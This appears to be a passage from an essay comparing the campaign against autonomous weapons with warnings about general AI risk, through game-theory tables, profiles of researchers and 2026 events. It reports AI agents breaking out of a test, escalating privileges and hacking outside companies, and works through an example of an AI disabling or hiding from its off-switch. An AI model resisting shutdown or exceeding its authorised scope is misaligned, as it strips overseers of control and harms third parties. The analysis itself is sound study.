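Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. They campaigned together against killer robots for years but responded differently to the appeals of 2023.

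When the extinction statement came out, Sharkey said that AI posed many dangers but that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one", and that most of the risk came from people who believed the hype. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, he argued that AI systems used in policing, courts, job interviews and airports had turned out to be inaccurate and prejudiced against women, disabled people and people of colour. He said that regulating those systems was urgent and that looking for risks that might never exist was a distraction.

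Sharkey's doubt that computers will soon outwit humanity follows naturally from his main objection to killer robots, which was that they could not reliably tell a civilian from a fighter or judge whether an attack was proportionate. His belief that computers are bad at recognising people gave him a reason to campaign against autonomous weapons, but it also counts against the campaign on general AI risk.

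His complaint about risks that do not yet exist is more awkward for a veteran of the weapons campaign, which had asked for a ban before the weapons existed. But in 2015 Russell could show that the parts of an autonomous weapon were already available, and nobody in 2023 could show the same for a machine that might exterminate humanity. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath made a related criticism of the extinction statement. It includes no scenario that could kill eight billion people, and he thought its authors should describe one.

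Martyn Thomas, a computer scientist at Gresham College, knew of no compelling reason why a computer could not do anything a brain can do. He suggested imagining many superintelligent aliens with internet access, and argued that unless someone can prove they could not eliminate humanity, it is prudent to treat them as a threat. His argument supports taking the danger seriously, but gives little help in deciding how much to spend on it compared with the discrimination that worried Sharkey, on which there was already a lot of research.

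Asaro signed the pause letter. His best-known argument against autonomous weapons is that killing a person lawfully requires a human to consider that individual case, much as a court must hear a defendant before punishing him. The argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Because it concerns what people may delegate, it extends more easily to other kinds of AI than Sharkey's complaint about accuracy. The pause letter's signatories likewise objected to delegating decisions about humanity's future to unelected technology leaders.

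That is a plausible reason for him to have signed, but his signature alone does not show that he feared extinction. Most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not fear it and mainly wanted to slow the industry down. Sharkey and Asaro may therefore have held more similar beliefs than the two appeals make it seem. A person could agree with Sharkey about discrimination and policing, doubt that AI would kill everyone, and still sign a letter asking companies to stop for six months.

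### Richard Sutton and the case for AI successors

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2017 he was one of the five researchers who asked Justin Trudeau to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Since 2023 he has argued in talks and interviews that AI will eventually take over from humanity, and that people should prepare for this instead of trying to prevent it.

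Sutton argues that nobody can stop AI everywhere, because humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence functions and then go beyond the human level to superintelligence. Over time, he argues, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He concludes that either AI or people enhanced by AI will succeed humanity as it now exists. He thinks people could regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

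Sutton shares much of this argument with the people who fear extinction. Bengio also believes that machines can surpass people, and the signatories of the pause letter also doubted that competitors would restrain themselves. Sutton differs from them mostly in what he thinks would be lost. Walsh denies Sutton's fourth step, that intelligence brings power. If Walsh is right, AI may surpass people without replacing them.

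The four steps show at most that the change will happen, not that people should welcome it. Death is inevitable too, and people still try to postpone it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, accepted the four steps but replied that "succession" covers a wide range of futures, some of them terrible. Parents do not control their children's lives, yet they try to raise them to be decent. So someone who agrees with Sutton that AI will take over still has reason to care a great deal about what sort of AI it is and whether it leaves people alive.

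Sutton's two positions are hard to reconcile. In 2017 he signed a letter stating that a machine deciding whom to kill is on the wrong side of a clear moral line. If AI successors one day run the world, they will presumably make life-and-death decisions, including those now left to courts and armies. Sutton could answer that the letter concerned unthinking machines that people use to kill other people, and that a successor would be a moral being in its own right. The letter does not mention such beings. Either way, he supported the campaign against autonomous weapons without concluding that humans must always stay in charge.

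Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto, his former supervisor and long-time collaborator. Barto signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. They developed the same technique together but came to hold very different views of its risks, which suggests that expertise in the technology does not settle the matter.

### Hassabis, Suleyman and Musk

Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with Shane Legg in 2010. Hassabis signed the 2015 weapons letter and the 2018 pledge, and Suleyman signed the founders' letter of 2017. Both later signed the extinction statement, Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind and Suleyman as head of Inflection AI. Hassabis declined to sign the pause letter because he thought a pause by itself would not achieve much.

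Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly after agreeing that nobody would use the lab's technology for military purposes. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

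In February 2025 Google removed that promise. Hassabis explained the new principles in a post with James Manyika, another senior executive, who had also signed the extinction statement. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The new principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law.

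The change does not show that Hassabis broke his pledge, because Google's old rule covered all weapons, while the pledge concerns only those that kill without a human decision. A company could help an army find targets without violating the pledge if an officer made each decision to kill, at least on a narrow reading of the word "support". Hassabis's reasoning has changed more than his formal commitment. In 2015 he signed a letter that asked governments not to start an arms race in AI, and ten years later he cited international competition as a reason to work with them on national security. His fear of extinction may have encouraged this, since someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic may badly want the countries he trusts to build it first.

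Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. The company had already been selling software and equipment to armed forces for years. In April 2025 an employee interrupted him on stage to protest against the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, and that September Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after an inquiry into mass surveillance. Suleyman did not run that part of the business, and a dispute about surveillance is little evidence of his views on autonomous weapons. It does show that a founder's signature may have little effect once he works for a much larger company with its own customers.

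Musk signed the 2015 and 2017 letters, the 2018 pledge and the pause letter, and was one of the Future of Life Institute's biggest donors. He seems to have regarded the pause letter more as a warning than a plan. He wrote on Twitter that developers would not heed it, "but at least it was said", and in June 2023 he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the pause letter and announced it that July. Two of its co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories.

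In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The contracts were for advanced AI in general, not specifically for weapons, so, as with Google, they do not prove that Musk broke the pledge. But he had joined both of the races he had warned about. The reasoning behind the warnings helps explain why, since a person who stops alone while everyone else goes ahead gives up his influence and prevents nothing. The pause letter called for everyone to stop together, but Musk's remark suggests that he did not expect them to.

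### Anthropic and the Department of War

The clearest dispute between an AI company and a military over autonomous weapons came in early 2026, though it didn't directly involve any signatories of the 2015 letter. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei had signed the extinction statement, was supplying its Claude models to the US defence department, which by then called itself the Department of War. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

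The department gave the company until 27 February to accept its terms. Amodei publicly refused the day before. He objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, and he offered to help with research to improve their reliability. He did not say that machines should never decide to kill. He accepted weapons with some autonomy, like those in Ukraine, and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove essential to national defence. When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court in March.

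Amodei takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously but would accept autonomous weapons once they work properly. Walsh and Sharkey doubt that AI will cause extinction and oppose the weapons on principle. Someone can therefore worry about extinction without opposing the weapons on principle, or the reverse. Amodei refuses for now because the weapons do not yet work properly, which is the argument Russell abandoned. The campaigners who wrote to Trudeau wanted a limit that would stay in place however accurate the weapons became.

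On the day of the deadline, Max Tegmark called for writing the company's red lines into law. He and Amodei wanted the same restriction on autonomous weapons for the moment, but they would disagree if engineers made the weapons reliable, because Tegmark had announced a pledge in 2018 whose signatories agreed that nobody should ever leave the decision to kill to a machine. A law could forbid fully autonomous weapons outright or only until they passed a reliability test, and an army that wanted them would have good reason to prefer the test.

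## Arguments that carried over to general AI

Walsh and Sharkey kept the two causes apart, but researchers who joined both have often used the same arguments for each. They say that a few people could cause mass destruction, that competition drives everyone to build something dangerous, that humans must stay in control, and that a machine can kill people without hating them.

### Mass destruction

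Autonomous weapons are scalable because software replaces the people who would otherwise operate them. Much general AI is scalable for the same reason. A criminal who wants to break into the computers of a thousand hospitals at once needs many skilled hackers, but if an AI system can do a hacker's work, he can run a thousand copies of it. Copying software costs almost nothing, whereas each extra drone has to be built and reach its victims.

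It is less clear that many copies would cause many deaths. A cyberattack kills people only if something they depend on stops working, and staff may be able to repair it or manage without it. By Aguirre's definition, a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) has to kill directly, so most cyberattacks would not qualify as one, however many copies took part.

Biological weapons are a greater worry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping governments or smaller groups to invent new biological weapons. The scale of the harm would come from the virus copying itself, whether or not AI helped to design it. AI would change who can make such a weapon by replacing some of the experts an attacker would otherwise have to recruit. The attacker would still need a laboratory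 and some practical skill, much as the owner of a drone swarm needs a manufacturer. Russell thought swarms would be tempting because attackers could choose their victims. They could not easily do so with a virus, and few armies want a weapon that may kill their own people.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether AGI will change the nuclear balance or mainly "democratize destructive capabilities". The second possibility resembles Russell's argument to the powerful states in Geneva that cheap weapons would help their weaker enemies most. The appeal to self-interest therefore still works for the misuse of general AI, but less well, because a government that restricted the technology would also give up some of its benefits to medicine, business and its own armed forces.

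None of this shows that people might lose control of AI. A million obedient drones are dangerous because they do what their owner wants. When Rendall and colleagues discuss loss of control, they do mention that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet, so switching off one machine would not stop it. But to explain why it would resist being switched off, they need the separate claim that this would prevent it from achieving almost any aim it might have.

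The extinction statement ranks the danger from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war" by how many people might die, not by how they would die. A government decides whether to launch its nuclear missiles, and fear of retaliation restrains it, but a rogue AI has no cities that anyone could threaten in return. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Aguirre co-wrote, also argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer as much as the developer's rivals. Pandemics are a closer comparison, because they can start without anyone intending them and they spread across borders.

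### The arms race

The signatories of the 2015 weapons letter argued that if one major power pressed ahead with AI weapons, the others would follow. An example with two countries shows why this can happen even if both would rather not. The scores in the table below are illustrative, higher is better, and Country A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
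| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to build the weapons. If B holds back, A scores 4 by building, because it gains an advantage, and 3 by also holding back. If B builds, A scores 1 by building and 0 by holding back, which leaves it exposed. A therefore does better to build whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

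Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each country gains by breaking its promise while the other keeps it. A treaty works only if inspections or penalties take away that gain.

The same reasoning applies to companies if the scores stand for customers and investment. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter wrote that AI companies were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not reliably control. In February 2026 Russell said he believed that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally". He said in an interview, which Business Recorder published as *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, that investors would fire anyone who tried. Bove reports Russell's view that competitors would quickly take the place of any company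 that disarmed. Russell said that some of the executives had said publicly that they wanted to disarm, and others had told him privately.

Executives risk nothing by saying they would stop if everyone else did, and nobody can check what they told Russell in private. But an executive in a prisoner's dilemma could mean it and still continue as long as the others did.

A government can order all the companies under its authority to stop at once. Max Tegmark relied on this in November 2024, when he told Euronews (2024) that American AI companies were in an arms race and that only national safety standards could end it. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so the weapons campaigners needed a treaty.

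In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024, Tegmark called the competition between those two countries to build AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He used the phrase again in a statement the next month, after a commission had advised the US Congress to fund a project like the wartime Manhattan Project to build AGI (Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, makes a more cautious claim. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that the people involved say they are racing and are going fast, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even if they consider only their own interests.

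If Tegmark and Grace are right, the scores change. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever anyone builds the technology, and both countries score a catastrophe as −10. Building alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 2.6. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| **A builds** | 2.6, −1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

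If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. If B builds, A still does better by building, because it faces the same catastrophe either way and holding back would also leave it behind. With these scores, the incentives change once the chance of catastrophe passes about 7%.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. Neither country wants to cheat, so an agreement only has to convince each that the other is keeping it. They conclude that inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect. In the example above, A should hold back if it is about 70% sure that B will.

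In this respect, a treaty on superintelligence would be easier to keep than one on drones. If the two races have different incentives, a treaty's success or failure in one is weak evidence about the other, which weakens Aguirre's claim that a weapons treaty would be a precedent for AGI.

Roussel and colleagues work out the idea in more detail. They assume that a country that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that one that pauses runs none. They then ask how bad the leaders must think a catastrophe would be, compared with how good a safe victory would be, before they prefer to pause. For two evenly matched countries in a contest where the winner takes everything, their formulas give these results:

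- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- Above that, each pauses even if the other races.

These figures assume that racing greatly improves a country's chances. When the result is less predictable, racing helps less, so the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it makes a pause look more attractive than a real one would be. In the paper, a country that pauses can still win the contest in complete safety, whereas under a real moratorium nobody would have a superintelligence to benefit from. The result also depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think governments have taken it more seriously since 2023, and cite the safety institutes several countries have set up. But Rendall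 and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he was thinking of the first table.

A government might also accept the danger and race anyway. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders think Chinese domination would be as bad as human extinction, they will build it. An article for the Lowy Institute calls this situation the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear coming second more.

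Overconfidence can have the same effect. In a 2023 Time article, Grace imagined people on thin ice who could all reach what they wanted by stepping carefully. One knows that running might break the ice, but he thinks that Bob, who is also on the ice, might run, and that he can run more carefully than Bob.

Other critics think talk of a race helps cause one. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also co-authored the research behind Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which describes how technology companies promote the story in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings. The article cites an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese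 dominance the greatest risk of AI. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) warned that such language gives China a reason to join the race. The AI Now Institute adds that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

Writers for Lawfare say the word "race" is also inaccurate, because AI competition has no finish line and rivals quickly copy each other's knowledge. The first point is weak, since the Cold War arms race had no finish line either. The second is better, because winning is worth less if the loser can soon catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, countries are more willing to pause when the prize is smaller.

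The critics have a good case about China. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They also note that the American government has allowed exports of some powerful AI chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if the two countries were racing. But they warn that China may feel forced to start racing if the American claim of a race becomes widely accepted. This doesn't affect Russell's remark, because the companies are competing regardless of what China does.

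The campaigners of 2015 were asking governments not to start a race. Russell and Tegmark still have a problem that those campaigners mostly avoided, because saying that a race is already under way gives opponents a reason to speed up. Tegmark told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the "arms race mentality is deeply dangerous". The phrase "suicide race" suits his purpose better than "arms race" because it does not suggest that there is anything to win.

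### The two meanings of human control

The weapons campaigners demand that a person decide on each use of lethal force. This is easy to confuse with the demand that people be able to correct or stop a system, because writers often use the same phrases for both. Roussel and colleagues warn of a superintelligence operating outside "meaningful human control", but they are worried that it would pursue aims people do not share. Katzke and Futerman use another phrase from the weapons debate when they write that nuclear weapons require "humans in the loop", but by loss of control they mean that nobody can constrain a superintelligence any longer.

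The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 likewise requires that developers be able to proceed "safely and controllably". "Controllably" can hardly mean that a person approves every action, since a superintelligence would act far too quickly and too often for that.

An army could meet the weapons campaigners' demand today by leaving the decision to fire with a soldier, but nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that people could simply switch it off, because it would have a reason to stop them and might persuade them to leave it running. The weapons campaigners therefore need a rule that armies will obey, while people worried about superintelligence need researchers to find a way to control it, and perhaps a ban on building it until they do.

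Treating the two demands as one would let people claim to have met both when they have met only one. A general could say his drones are under human control because he can recall them. An officer might approve every target an AI system proposes, while the system selects the information he sees. He would make each decision to kill, but if the system were pursuing its own aim, he might be unable to notice or correct it. A treaty that required human control of military AI without defining control would let each government choose whichever demand was easier to meet.

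Controlling nuclear weapons requires a person who both decides whether to launch and can tell when a warning is false. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which could tempt weaker nuclear powers to let machines make launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Several countries have given assurances that they will not automate launch decisions, but keeping a person in charge is not enough, because leaders may rely too heavily on an AI system's judgement and an enemy may have manipulated the system.

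Both demands leave open which people should have control. Opponents of autonomous weapons had objected that an autocrat's robots would never refuse to shoot. Katzke and Futerman raise the same objection to an obedient superintelligence. They point out that if it obeyed its operators perfectly, it would give a handful of people decisive power over their own country, and might make a coup much easier. They want it to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

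The objection also applies well to general AI but, as Aguirre saw with weapons, people may be unable to correct a machine that can refuse orders. Engineers would have to design the machine to distinguish an illegal order from a legitimate order to shut down, and its operators might disagree about which was which.

### Danger without malice

Russell used his chess comparison to show that a machine can kill without hatred or consciousness. Stephen Hawking made a similar point about superintelligence in a remark quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He said that someone who floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric plant wants the electricity and is probably not "an evil ant-hater".

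In February 2026, Russell warned that AI systems might take control with human civilisation as "collateral damage", a military term for people whom an army kills without targeting them. A superintelligence could likewise destroy humanity without intending to, by using up resources that people need.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that a machine can be a threat without being conscious. Developers train AI systems to follow increasingly complex strategies, and a good strategy works whether or not the system experiences anything.

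The argument that a machine needs no malice to do harm does not explain where the harm comes from, and the source differs between weapons and general AI. A drone commits a massacre when a malicious person sends it to do so. If nobody wants a massacre, a drone that works properly will not carry one out. To argue that a superintelligence might kill people against everyone's wishes, Russell and others have to explain how it could come to have a harmful aim.

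Rendall and colleagues give two explanations. The designers may specify the wrong objective, so that the system does what they asked for instead of what they wanted, like the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Or they may reward the right behaviour in training without knowing why the system behaves that way. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training and very different behaviour afterwards. The chess comparison suits the first explanation better, because a chess program's objective is known.

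Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems already pursue rewards by knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them. Their sources include OpenAI's own August 2026 report on a hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This rule-breaking is some evidence that AI systems can do harm without malice, but much weaker evidence that they would try to take power from people.

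James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence, which is supposed to be something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This is a fair reply to the claim that the idea is nonsense, but it gives no reason to think that danger from a superintelligence is likely.

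Expert opinion does not settle how likely AI is to seek power. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, wrote that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

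## Arguments that had to be rebuilt for general AI

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark could describe a race between AI companies much as they had described one between armies. But much of their case against autonomous weapons depended on facts that are not true of a superintelligence. A drone obeys its owner, shops were already selling its parts in 2015, and civilians can live without it. General AI also differs from weapons in who builds it, how a treaty could define it and what an inspector could look for.

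### Harm that no user intends

The signatories of the 2015 weapons letter feared terrorists, dictators and warlords. In the text that Stop Killer Robots (2015) published, every killing they describe is one that a person intends. Their argument needed only two premises, that the weapons would work and that some of the people who got them would want to commit murder, and there is plenty of historical evidence for the second.

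People who fear the misuse of general AI can argue in the same way. Those who fear loss of control have to argue instead that developers could build a system with an unintended aim, fail to notice in time, and then be unable to stop it.

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the harm | The user | No person |
| What has to happen | The system obeys somebody who wants to do harm | The system pursues an aim nobody intended, and people cannot stop it |
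| If engineers make the system more obedient | The danger grows | The danger shrinks |
| If only responsible people have the system | The danger shrinks | The danger remains |
| Main evidence | What people have done with other weapons and tools | Theory, tests and a few incidents |

Warning about general AI put the campaigners in an awkward position. Russell had wanted the public to forget the *Terminator* films, and wrote in 2022 that a conscious, malicious Skynet, the films' computer system, "has never been a real problem". A year later he signed a letter that warned of losing control of civilisation. His position was consistent, because he still thought that a dangerous machine needs neither consciousness nor hatred. But in the second film Skynet attacks humanity because its operators try to switch it off, and Russell does fear a machine that resists being switched off.

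He and others therefore had to explain why a machine with no wish to live would resist being switched off. Suppose an AI system gets 100 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20% chance that the staff will switch it off first. Its expected score is 80 points if it leaves the switch alone. If it can disable the switch, and doing so deducts 5 points, its expected score rises to 95. A system that plans well and aims only to maximize its expected score will disable the switch.

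Engineers could deduct 50 points for touching the switch. Disabling it would then earn only 45 points, but the system might do just as well by hiding whatever would make the staff want to use the switch. The engineers would have to foresee every such workaround. Russell instead proposes a machine that is uncertain what people want, so that it has a reason to let them stop it.

The example shows that a system could resist without malice, but not that real systems will. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing a score into them, and training produces tendencies that nobody fully understands, which may include a tendency to accept correction. The argument about misuse is stronger because nobody doubts that some people want to kill others.

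### Forecasts and tests in place of a parts list

The 2015 signatories wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and Russell could support this by pointing to the vehicles, cameras, software and explosives that already existed. Nobody knows what the parts of a superintelligence would be, so people who warned about it had to rely on forecasts and on tests of existing systems.

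In 2023 this evidence was thin. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter described AI systems as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited two reports on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote one, and researchers at Microsoft, its main investor, wrote the other. Both companies had an interest in praising the model. Even an accurate test of GPT-4 could not show how much more progress the same methods would produce.

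In research published in June 2026, Anthropic argued that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). If AI systems take over designing their successors, each generation might build the next faster than people could, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. David Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand this work over completely to a system whose aims were not clearly the right ones.

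In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had acted far outside their authorised scope. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and had made at least one of the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in network software, gained greater privileges on the company's machines, and reached one with internet access. They concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the problems and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and further flaws. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that they hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

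This incident makes Russell's 2015 method partly usable for loss of control. An AI system that escaped its developer for good would need to find weaknesses in computers, move from one to another and ignore the limits of its task. OpenAI's models did all three. Such a system would also need to hide from investigators, keep itself running after people had decided to stop it, and have some aim that lasted longer than a test. The models did not manage this. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it without help, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model. Less reassuringly, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

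The case for feasibility is therefore much stronger than it was in 2023, but Russell's case against weapons was stronger still because he could list every part he needed. The largest gap concerns aims. A Google DeepMind safety researcher who uses the name Xerxes, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

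The argument still depends heavily on forecasts. In a joint statement that July, those employees wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The companies know more than anyone else about how close they are, but they also need investors, who find such claims appealing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, divides the statement into three claims: that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, and that governments should prepare a way to slow it down. A person can doubt the first claim and still accept the third, because it can be worth preparing for something unlikely.

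### The cost of doing without

An army that gives up autonomous weapons loses some advantages, which Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists. The weapons can work where radio links fail or where commanders would not want to send soldiers. They can make up for a shortage of troops, and cheap ones are expendable. But a ban would not affect hospitals, schools or shops. The 2015 signatories even argued that a ban would protect AI's civilian benefits, because they feared that killer robots would turn the public against AI as a whole.

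With general AI, the technology's benefits became an argument against the campaigners. A government could ban dangerous drones and keep useful ones, but it cannot divide general AI this way, because the same system can help a chemist find a drug and a criminal find a poison.

The signatories of the pause letter answered that humanity could enjoy a long "AI summer". The phrase plays on "AI winter", researchers' name for the periods when AI disappointed its backers and funding fell. In an AI summer, companies would stop training more powerful systems, but people would keep using the existing ones while engineers made them more accurate and reliable. Society would have time to adapt, and people would forgo only the benefits that the next systems could have added.

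This is a good answer for a six-month pause, since most businesses had barely begun to use GPT-4. It is weaker for a prohibition with no end date, like the one FLI proposed for superintelligence in 2025. If more powerful AI could find cures that existing systems cannot, people would die waiting for it.

Any estimate of how many deaths a delay would cause depends on guesses. About 60 million people die each year. If more powerful AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, a six-month delay would cause 3 million deaths and a ten-year delay 60 million. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The six-month delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The ten-year delay would have to reduce it by more than 0.75 points.

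Anyone who considers extinction a serious possibility will find both thresholds low. But the calculation does not show whether a delay would reduce the risk. The danger would be the same afterwards if researchers learned nothing useful in the meantime, and it might be greater if only careful companies stopped, because careless ones could overtake them.

One commenter quoted by thezvi used to think slowing down was pointless, and still believes that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He now thinks another six months "might decide how this goes", because AI agents make the best safety researchers he knows much faster. The same agents also speed up the people who build more powerful systems, so his argument works only if those people stop.

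In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turn the idea of an AI summer into a proposed treaty. It would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep the AI applications that are already safe. Like any treaty that delays more powerful systems, it would not give anyone the cures that only those systems could find.

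### Researchers who build what they warn about

In 2015 the signatories wrote that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons", just as most chemists have no interest in building chemical ones. Most of those who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge to take no part in such work could do so easily, because they had never planned to do it. But many of the field's best-paid researchers work on general AI full time, including some who fear it.

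These researchers issued their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Its 1,224 initial signatories all worked at leading AI companies. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

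The 2018 pledge required signatories to turn down certain jobs, but "Pacing the Frontier" does not require them to stop training larger models. Its signatories explained that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and Nolan reports that experts think a company that did would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors.

If these researchers refused to build general AI, someone else probably would, but an engineer at an arms company could say the same about killer robots. If he refuses to build one, his employer can hire someone else, and if the employer refuses, a rival can take the contract. The campaigners of 2018 asked people to refuse anyway. Researchers who keep building general AI therefore need a further reason, such as a belief that the technology will be safer if worried people help develop it. That belief may be right, but it is also very convenient for them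 because it justifies continuing their work.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the statement more harshly. In his view, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the bridge's potential for better commutes. thezvi also wished the opening sentence had been stronger, but he thought the statement's cautious wording had allowed so many senior people to sign. The bridge comparison leaves out competition, since halting one AI project could lead a rival to build a more dangerous system.

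People signed the statement for different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seemed better than a panicked response to a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what the tools should look like and hoped they would not become excessive. Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman wanted the companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in.

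Most employees did not sign. According to a count by Andrew Trask, which thezvi reproduces, early signatures equaled 9.8% of the people who listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The LinkedIn totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers may well be higher. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, so signing probably put few careers at risk.

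The signatories know these systems firsthand, as few of the people who signed earlier appeals did. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, has spent years studying computer security and machine learning. She based her support on tests showing that AI agents can find and exploit real weaknesses in software. Such people help a government more by telling it what they know than by refusing to do the work on moral grounds, provided that it acts on what they tell it.

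Refusal began as a response to autonomous weapons, and it evidently still has support in that debate, even among people who build general AI. Early in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the employees urged their own companies to resist similar pressure.

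### Function, training level and outcome

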